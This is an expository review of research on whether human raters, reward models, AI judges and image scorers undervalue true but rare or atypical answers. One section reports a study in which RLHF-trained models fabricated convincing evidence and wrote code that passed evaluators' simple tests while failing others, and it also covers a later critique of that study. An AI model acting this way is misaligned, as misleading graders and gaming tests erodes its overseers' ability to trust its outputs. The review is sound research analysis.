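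Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, found a similar adjustment with news. People who saw a mostly false feed were more likely to misjudge a true headline, and those who saw a mostly true feed were more likely to misjudge a false one. Errors on the less common type were also faster, which suggests they came from a first impression. A later paper, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reports the same pattern in a replication that paid participants for accuracy, and concludes that these impressions work like a Bayesian prior. Orchinik also found that the prior carried over into new settings, where it can be less useful if the proportion of true headlines is different.

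The effect of rarity is easier to see in visual search, because the target is there in the picture. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in an artificial version of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect occurs partly because people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. They missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare, about 3 per 1,000 images instead of 35, but even one miss can be serious if the object is a weapon.

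Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. They showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People also broadened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal as clear examples became rare.

Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), a team including Levari and Wolfe found that people became stricter about a rare category when they were told after each judgment whether they were right, and looser without that feedback. Orchinik's results show a similar tension. Mostly false feeds made people doubt true headlines, while outlandish headlines made milder ones more believable. A rater could be subject to both effects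 at once.

### Falsehoods that sound right

A grader who relies on plausibility will also accept falsehoods that sound right, and training could teach a model to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers to problems with known solutions. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.

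In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the passage had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training, on questions it got wrong both times.

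| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed others.

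In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran part of this work and found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. As a result, trying to answer correctly would have earned it little extra reward.

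They then corrected the setup for the reward model trained on general chat preferences. They used a newer model that could read the whole passage, had it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original setup. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the pattern also depended on the model or prompts.

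The original team replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer either, and that widely used training software often cuts off long inputs. The point about limited time is a fair defense of a reward model that can't check everything. It is a weaker defense of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

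Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or re-run the other two experiments, though they found cut-off inputs in the programming task as well. It remains true that readers with three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained on these flawed rewards, but the corrected experiment gives good reason to doubt that ordinary preference training has the same effect. Neither result is much evidence about rare truths, because Wen and colleagues measured the danger that people approve plausible errors.

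### Paid raters of model outputs

Raters differ from people judging headlines in several ways, and some of these differences probably matter more than others.

Time limits seem to make people more credulous. When Shevchenko and colleagues limited reading time to seven seconds, ratings of false news rose by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, while ratings of true news didn't change significantly. A hurried rater may therefore be more likely to accept a plausible error than to reject a surprising truth, but this may not hold for long technical answers, which take much more reading than a headline.

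Expertise and tools can help a rater recognize a rare truth. A doctor may notice the detail that makes an unusual diagnosis likely, and a search engine may turn up a source for a strange historical fact. But they help only if the rater uses them well. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, and participants in news experiments usually judge a headline without researching it.

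Mild doubt could count more heavily against a surprising claim when raters must choose between two answers than when they use a scale. Someone who thinks a surprising claim has a 40% chance of being true can express that on a scale. A rater who has to choose between that claim and a familiar one with a 60% chance will pick the familiar one, and the recorded preference is the same as if the rater had been certain. Some of the doubt averages out over many raters, but not if they all lean the same way.

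The proportion of good answers matters too. As models improve, errors become rarer, and both Orchinik's and Wolfe's findings suggest that raters would miss more of them. If raters never learn whether they were right, they might instead start to count more things as errors, as Levari's participants came to count more dots as blue, and mark down correct answers that merely look odd.

The news experiments come closest to a matched comparison of surprising and expected truths, but they don't match true headlines for evidence or vary how surprising the headlines are. A version for paid raters could also mix in false answers and vary the time limit and access to a search engine.

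## Reward models and AI judges that score text

Many of the grades that shape a language model come from other language models. An AI judge is a language model, and developers normally build a reward model by adapting a pretrained one to output a score. Both could favor familiar text because they learned to from raters' choices, or because pretraining taught them to give common words and phrases a high probability.

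### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score common words too high. They had ten openly released models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 replies for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. They repeated this for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

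Next they looked up how often each word occurs in written and spoken English, and regressed each reply's score on the logarithm of its frequency. A positive slope means that more common words score higher. That alone is weak evidence that the models favor common words, because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones, and a positive word is a better answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They therefore added each word's emotional value to the regression, using word lists from psychology. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a significantly positive slope (p < 0.05).

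| Question | Frequency alone | Adjusted for emotional value |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

For the "best" question, the adjustment removes most of the effect. The "worst" question is more informative because, in most of the models, common words also scored well as names for the worst thing ever. They should have scored badly there if they scored well only because they are cheerful.

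Emotional value is a crude measure of merit, though. "War" is a better answer than "mildew" to the question about the worst thing ever, and it is also the more common word. The counts show how widespread the effect is but not how large. The ten models are also not independent tests, since all of them build on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3.

Rare words can still score very well. One small reward model ranked "felicity" and "sonder" among its top answers for the greatest thing ever. John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. But "sonder" also scored well as the worst thing ever, so its high score may have had little to do with how well it answered the question.

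Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference for common words comes from the pretrained model. This fits their finding that reward models with the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after adjusting for leaderboard position. If they are right, a reward model could sharpen a language model's output in the way that Zhang and colleagues derived, even if raters did not prefer familiar text. The experiment concerns word frequency and taste, since none of its three questions has a true answer.

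### What a hedge costs

Answers that are true but rare are often hedged. A doctor who suspects an unusual disease on partial evidence should say so tentatively, and a careful model would do the same. A reward model that penalizes hedging will therefore penalize rare truths more often than common ones, even if it doesn't penalize rarity itself.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five reward models penalize hedged answers, including the model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The researchers used math, reasoning and general knowledge questions with known answers. They wrote each answer in a flat version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure". When they hedged only the right answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged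 from 9.4 points for an older model to 30.6 for a small recent one. On grade-school math problems, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged right answer above a flat wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

Some penalty for hedging is fair, because people tend to hedge when they are less sure. A grader that can't check an answer can reasonably treat a hedge as a sign that the answer may be wrong. But a grader that can often tell right from wrong should at least prefer the hedged answer when both answers are wrong. The top model preferred the unhedged answer about 98% of the time when both were wrong on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

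During training, a model could avoid the penalty for hedging in two ways. It could state the unusual answer without the hedge, which would make it overconfident, or it could switch to a more usual answer that needs no hedge, which would lose the rare truth. Fein and colleagues scored fixed answers and didn't train a model on the rewards, so they couldn't observe which would happen. They also added the same hedge to every answer, whether the fact was common or obscure.

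Reward models can also penalize unexpected answers for their length, because these answers usually need more explanation than expected ones. The team had a model rewrite correct math solutions at nearly three times the length. The older reward model favored the long versions. The developers of the four newer ones had tried to remove that preference but overcorrected, so those models favored the short versions. One of them picked the right answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% when it was long.

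When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models also favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right. Someone who asks about a strange symptom will probably guess a common cause, so this bias would tend to work against the rare one.

The study also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 chatbot responses, the team calculated how predictable each was to one language model compared with the median of nine others. Rewards correlated only weakly with this relative predictability, at about 0.1 on average, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how responses rank. For some pairs of reward model and language model, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

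The result shows that reward models score some styles of chatbot prose higher than others. It doesn't show whether they favor typical text in general, because the comparison with the median removes the predictability common to all the language models, which is most of what typicality means.

### AI judges and predictable text

The finding that AI judges favor predictable text goes back to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), a study of why judges favor their own writing. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two chatbots and vote for the better one. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's response, but only 42.5% when they had preferred the other chatbot's.

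Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own responses because those responses are predictable to them. They measured predictability by perplexity, which rises with the average surprise per token, so a response with low perplexity is highly typical under the judge's own probabilities. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with human voters' choices in each group. In four of the six models they first tested, the judge's choices followed perplexity more closely than the voters' did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the responses. The choices of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later also followed perplexity more closely than the voters' did.

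GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but the team couldn't obtain its perplexities, so the explanation remains untested for that model. People also favor typical text, as the HelpSteer ratings suggest, so a judge that favors it more than voters do has a bias on top of theirs. But nobody checked which responses were correct, so the difference between judges and voters may have another explanation. Voters may have noticed mistakes that these fairly weak judges missed, and a judge that can't detect mistakes has to rely mostly on how natural the text looks. Wataoka and colleagues similarly suggest that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand.

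Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at responses that were highly predictable to the judge, where self-preference should disappear if predictability were the whole cause. It persisted on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no self-preference), but nearly vanished on health questions, at 1.03. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preferences between answers in different languages correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences.

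### Following a judge through training

If preference training passes on raters' taste for typical text, a trained judge should favor predictable text more than the base model it came from. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released copies from several training stages. Each copy wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of the other family's stories.

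The writing did become more predictable. The average surprise per token, measured with the other family's base model, was 7% to 9% lower in stories from the trained OLMo-2 models than in stories from their base model, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Almost all of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, which agrees with much of the evidence on mode collapse.

The judging hardly changed. For each pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each story being the better one, and estimated how this depended on the difference in predictability, holding length constant. The estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point in every trained judge. With only ten story prompts, the study could have missed a larger change, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound on the increase: about 5 points for the pairs that differed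 most in predictability and 2.7 points for an average pair.

This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people rather than with the judges' own earlier versions. A judge could favor predictable text from the start and keep doing so. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favored predictable stories, by 2 to 3 points on an average pair, though Zephyr's base model showed no clear preference. The OLMo-2 result fits the idea that such a preference can come from pretraining.

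The study is limited because short stories have no correct answer, it used only ten prompts, and its 7-billion-parameter models are far smaller than the judges that leading labs can use. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for the output of a particular stage.

The researchers tried to fix that last problem by getting one model to write equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but they couldn't. More random sampling made the stories less predictable, but it also made some of them less coherent. The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs, so a judge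 that marks down unpredictable writing may often be right.

Judges can also err in the opposite direction. When asked which text was more creative, one Zephyr judge chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

### Questions the judge can't answer

When an AI judge scores factual answers, its knowledge probably matters more than its preferences. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 hard business and finance questions with reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six language models to these questions and 40 math and reasoning problems. Five of the models also acted as judges, so the team could test whether a model graded answers better when it could answer the question itself.

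Judges without a correct reference answer agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa for choosing between a right and a wrong response fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

The cause is that a right answer looks like a mistake when it disagrees with the judge's own wrong answer. This could affect rare truths in particular, because models are least likely to have learned facts that seldom appear in their training text, so questions about such facts should be common among those a judge can't answer. But kappa falls both when judges mark right answers wrong and when they mark wrong answers right, so the low figure could partly reflect judges that are too lenient.

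Newer judges can answer more of these questions than GPT-4o could, which should move the problem to harder questions without removing it.

Every judge graded better with an expert's reference answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with one than GPT-4o did without. But the reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

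When researchers replace a correct reference answer with a false one, AI judges often disregard the replacement and grade by what they learned in training. What they learned is correct in that experiment, but the same tendency could lead a judge to disregard a correct reference that looks false and reject a true answer.

### Right answers missing from the list

In two studies that counted each kind of error separately, judges rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge was given the official answers to legal questions and used them to grade other answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that human graders marked right and accepted 3% of those they marked wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts, but the judge rejected them because they weren't specific enough, not because they were rare.

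Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested three judges that received a list of accepted answers to each trivia question. The judges withheld 16% to 20% of the available credit from right answers and gave 3% to 7% to wrong ones, largely because the lists omitted some correct answers. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers marked wrong in the original dataset were factually right, while 4% of those marked right were wrong.

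In an earlier sample, the team had found 26 correct answers that the dataset marked wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the list gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with facts retrieved from an outside source gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

This is probably the closest evidence that AI judges penalize true but rare answers. People who list accepted answers are likely to write down the usual ones, so an unusual right answer is more likely to be missing. But Feng and colleagues didn't measure how common the missing answers were, and some were ordinary answers in different words.

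Their remedy, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches the list. It checks other answers against a short factual note, which a language model writes from Wikipedia passages after seeing the question but not the answer. With FactForm, right answers lost 8% of the credit and wrong ones gained 7%. It may help less with obscure facts, because when Wikipedia doesn't settle the question, the judge again relies on its own knowledge to grade answers that differ from the list, and it gives almost no credit to any it considers incorrect.

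Grading errors can change what a system says even if nobody retrains the model. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues marked answers right only if they exactly matched one on the list, and used those grades to adjust the model's stated confidence. The grading missed 42% of the right answers. They then simulated a system that answers only if its confidence is at least 80%. With the adjusted confidence, the system gave 57 fewer right answers per 100 than with the unadjusted confidence, and held back only about 8 more wrong ones. On new questions the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

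When a question has more than one defensible answer, a panel of judges may reject the less popular one. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai law questions. Where the grading rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with a human panel would build in that majority reading. The sample is small, and because neither reading was false, the result is evidence about lost variety.

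No published experiment seems to vary how rare a fact is while holding its truth fixed, either for reward models or for AI judges. PlausibleQA, one of the question sets that Fein and colleagues used, provides some of the data needed for such a test, because it rates how plausible each wrong answer is. If the right answers were rated in a similar way, researchers could check whether a reward model's accuracy falls as the truth becomes less plausible. They would still need to compare questions that are otherwise equally hard for the reward model.

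### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Developers can correct some biases without retraining the reward model. As it reads an answer, a reward model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its last layer turns the activation into a score. To find the part that represents hedging, Fein and colleagues took the average activation for hedged answers and subtracted the average for flat ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activation h of every answer before the last layer scored it:

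corrected activation = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the activation points in the hedging direction.

The correction cut the average penalty for a hedged right answer from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the reward models mostly scored the unhedged version higher when they had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version higher when they hadn't.

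Other biases were harder to remove. The same method couldn't reliably stop reward models from favoring a user's wrong guess without also making them less likely to favor a right one. The team concluded that this kind of simple correction can't remove sensitivity to writing style either. A related correction for answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence doubled one reward model's calibration but cut another's by more than half at the same strength.

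Correcting for typicality would require many pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how typical they are. The failed attempt to write such pairs of stories suggests they are hard to produce. Pairs of short factual answers may be easier to write, because researchers can check their correctness and keep the wording plain.

### When one correction makes another bias worse

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which involved three of the same researchers, shows that correcting one bias can make training push a model towards another. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the top reward model from the hedging study and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

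| Result after training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favored confident answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions didn't change, so the harm appeared when the model had to produce an answer itself. The results don't show whether the trivia answers the model stopped getting right were the obscure ones.

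In the run without a length penalty, the reward model was one that had penalized hedging by an average of 27 points in the earlier study, yet training on it didn't change the language model's stated confidence or trivia accuracy. So a biased grade doesn't always change behavior, at least in a fairly short run on one small model. The bias had a visible effect only when the length penalty pushed in the same direction.

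Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out this kind of side effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing cases in which the same corrected reward model has identical test results, but training on it helps with one reference model and does harm with another. A fixed set of scored answers contains no information about which reference model a developer will use. To detect the harm, developers have to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure accuracy along with other traits, such as length, confidence and flattery. The team surveyed 30 papers on bias correction, and none reported enough to show that a correction worked without shifting the bias elsewhere.

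The team also re-tested the length correction from *One Bias After Another* by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest corrected reward. Quality improved with four of the five reward models but fell in at least one test with the fifth.

Subtracting points for predictable text would be an awkward way to correct a reward's typicality bias, because predictable text is often better. The penalty might help some rare but true answers, but it might also favor garbled sentences or confident nonsense. Any test of such a reward would have to measure accuracy on both common and rare facts.

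That kind of test needs answers that someone has verified. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of verified labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge. Since true but rare answers make up a small share of ordinary answers, a random sample of that size might contain only a handful, and researchers would have to seek them out to measure how the judge treats them.

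## Image scorers that prefer the typical picture

It's hard to test whether text graders penalize rare truths, because an answer's truth is hard to separate from its wording and familiarity. It's easier to check whether a generated picture is correct, because the prompt determines what the picture must contain and anyone can look. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) used this to build a test called ProtoBias. In each pair of pictures, the correct one shows an unusual example of what the prompt asks for, and the wrong one shows a typical example.

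The test draws on prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. In this theory, people organize a category around its best examples, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. The best examples share many features with other members of the category and few with members of other categories.

In a 1975 study described in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), Rosch measured typicality by having 209 people rate how well 565 items represented their categories. Typicality is different from frequency. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that chickens are common but not very typical birds. So ProtoBias is about atypical members of a category, which aren't necessarily rare.

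### One branch by the pond

One prompt describes an animal near a pond with "exactly one small branch in the background". A language model wrote two more specific versions. The correct version made the animal a cockroach and kept everything else. The wrong version made it a cat and changed the branch detail, for example to two branches. An image generator then drew both versions.

The scorer rates each picture against the original prompt, which names no species, and passes if it scores the cockroach picture strictly higher. Both pictures show an animal, so the cat picture is wrong only because of the branch.

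The full set contains 45,400 such pairs, covering animals, objects (such as a bean bag paired with a chair) and people. Three language models wrote the prompts and three image generators drew the pictures, which reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies. Two other language models removed prompts that changed more than the intended detail. Two vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, then checked each picture against its description. A person who rechecked 900 of these decisions disagreed with 14% of them.

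Six raters with graduate training compared 900 of the pairs. Roy and colleagues also tested several automatic scorers. CLIPScore measures how closely a picture fits a prompt, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. PickScore is a reward model built by further training a CLIP model on people's choices between pictures. GPT-5 served as an AI judge. The table shows how often each grader chose the correct picture.

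| Grader | Animals | Objects and people |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 91% | 82% to 86% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% to 54% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% to 34% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% to 32% |

### Below chance and near chance

A scorer that failed to detect the extra branch and had no bias between cats and cockroaches would be right about half the time, so a result near 50% may mean only that the scorer failed to detect the violation. CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse, so something about the wrong pictures must raise their scores, and the obvious candidate is the typical subject.

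GPT-5's result is harder to compare with chance because Roy and colleagues count ties as failures. GPT-5 graded each picture separately from 1 to 4, so two pictures can easily get the same grade. CLIPScore and PickScore produce decimals that almost never tie. In an earlier version of the study, with 1,000 pairs, when GPT-5 failed on animals and objects, the wrong picture's average lead was 0.000, so those failures were all ties. If that also holds for the larger set, GPT-5 often failed to detect the violation but rarely graded the typical picture higher.

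GPT-5's failure rate also depends heavily on how the pairs were made. It was 24% in the earlier version and 44% to 49% in the later one, while CLIPScore's stayed around 70%.

Two controls would show how much of the failure comes from typicality. One would compare pictures of a cockroach and a cat, each with one branch, so that only the animal differs. The other would compare pictures of the same animal with the right and wrong number of branches. Roy and colleagues report neither control, and the unusual picture is the correct one in all their pairs.

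This matters because a scorer that can't count branches but gives cats a tiny advantage would choose the cat almost every time. Its typicality bias would be weak, and we couldn't conclude that it gives typicality more weight than errors it can detect.

The wrong number of branches might also raise the score by itself. When a prompt asks for exactly one branch, the wrong picture will often have more, and a scorer that responds to the word "branch" may rate it as a better match. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) makes this more plausible. It tested prompts that mention things a picture shouldn't show as real, such as something a character only imagines. For each prompt, the same generator produced one picture with this mistake and one without it. CLIPScore, PickScore and another reward model, HPSv2, scored the wrong picture higher in 64% to 66% of pairs, while an AI judge scored the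 correct one higher in 88%.

Some pairs showing people also use descriptions that nobody can verify from a picture, such as "an uneducated person". For negative descriptions like this, the picture counted as correct shows someone from a group the researchers class as privileged, and the one counted as wrong shows someone from a disadvantaged group. Results for the pairs showing people are therefore evidence about stereotypes as much as about correctness.

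### Rabbits with four ears

Another experiment comes closer to isolating typicality, but its models answer questions about pictures rather than score them. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They asked 16 vision-language models to count the ears, legs or wheels.

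The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of their wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number. If the models were merely bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been spread over several numbers. People saw each picture for only a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

Base rates can't justify these errors. Four-eared rabbits are so rare that anyone should doubt a report of one, but here the picture clearly shows the four ears. The models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

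Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised average accuracy on the altered ones by only 4.3 points. Turning on reasoning for four of the models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, answered without reasoning, and Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

A year earlier, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that five leading models answered correctly only 17% of the time when shown altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. About 76% of their answers matched the usual version. Vision-language models are also used as judges, and a judge with this bias could reject a correct picture of something unusual, though neither study tested this.

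### What the raters were asked

PickScore learned from people's choices, yet it did badly on a test that people find fairly easy. This is partly because the test's raters and the people who trained PickScore had different instructions. Roy and colleagues told their raters to check counts, colors and positions, and not to prefer a picture for being common or attractive. The people whose choices trained PickScore had little reason to count branches, because they were told to click the image "you personally prefer" (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*).

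Raters for other datasets consider more than personal taste, but they don't always put accuracy first. HPSv2's raters ranked pictures on quality and on how well they matched the prompt, and gave priority to quality, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Careful instructions seem to reduce the influence of taste without removing it. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces, telling them the faces were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. This tendency was weaker when they were asked about image quality than when they were asked about aesthetic preference, but it remained.

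Raters' taste can't be the whole explanation for the ProtoBias results, though. CLIPScore did about as badly as PickScore or worse, and CLIP was trained on captions rather than preferences. PickScore's developers started from a CLIP model, so PickScore may have inherited the weakness. Preference training didn't fix it, but nothing in the results suggests that the training made it worse.

### Ugly on request

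Preference training does seem to make scorers favor the typical picture when a prompt asks for an unattractive one. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary picture captions and had a model rewrite them to ask for things like blur, poor lighting or a grim mood. Image generators drew a picture from each original and rewritten caption. The researchers then checked which of the two pictures each scorer rated higher for the rewritten prompt.

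| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the picture that fit the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

A large vision-language model chose the picture that better fit the prompt, and its choices agreed well with people's (kappa of 0.80). Several of the reward models are built on BLIP and CLIP, which are relatively small models that match pictures with text. The high scores of BLIP and CLIP suggest that the prompts weren't too difficult, and that preference training made the reward models favor attractive pictures even when the prompt asked for something else.

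PickScore chose correctly 85% of the time on this test but about a third of the time on ProtoBias. The changes requested in this test affect the whole picture, so they are probably easier to detect than an extra branch.

In a more controlled comparison, Guo and colleagues made happy pictures and edited only the emotion, to show anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 also did worse than chance on fear (32%) and sadness (44%).

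HPSv3's training data may have made this worse. Its developers accepted only raters whose choices matched those of professional artists at least 80% of the time, and they trained only on pairs where raters agreed almost completely. This filtering makes the data more consistent but removes many cases in which tastes differ.

These are errors because the lower-scoring picture is the one that follows the prompt. But those pictures are unattractive rather than improbable, so the study shows a bias against unattractive pictures and provides little evidence about how scorers treat accurate but rare ones.

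### Doctors and base rates

Some image scorers' ratings seem to depend partly on how common something is. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. For prompts about occupations, pictures of men tended to score higher when US labor statistics showed that most people in the job were men, and pictures of women tended to score higher when most were women.

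If a prompt asks for a doctor and doesn't mention gender, a picture of a woman and a picture of a man can both be correct. The share of women among doctors doesn't affect whether either picture fits, so no penalty for the less common one is justified. The scores also didn't follow the base rates exactly. The scorers gave higher scores to pictures of men even in many jobs held mostly by women, but didn't give higher scores to pictures of women in jobs held mostly by men. The effect was weaker in a dataset where uniforms and backgrounds provided more evidence about the job.

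### When generators chase the score

Optimizing pictures for these scores can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues raised the score by adjusting the random noise the generator starts from, leaving the generator itself unchanged. They prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized for HPSv2.1. After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of the faces, as predicted by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87.

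Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same method with prompts that didn't mention race, starting from pictures of people a classifier had labeled as not White. After optimization, the classifier labeled 89% of them as White with an HPS reward model, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. This shows how strongly a scorer can push toward one kind of picture, although the loss is one of variety rather than truth.

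Training a generator on the scores has less consistent effects. Guo and colleagues tested DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of prompts asking for unattractive pictures, its picture fit the prompt no better than the one it made from the ordinary caption, a significantly worse result than that of the version it started from. A different generator trained on PickScore showed no significant loss on the same measure, although its pictures became more conventionally attractive.

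Generators trained this way can also lose variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to optimizing too far toward the reward model's existing biases. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) instead attributes it to scoring each picture separately, which lets a generator earn a high reward for making the same picture repeatedly.

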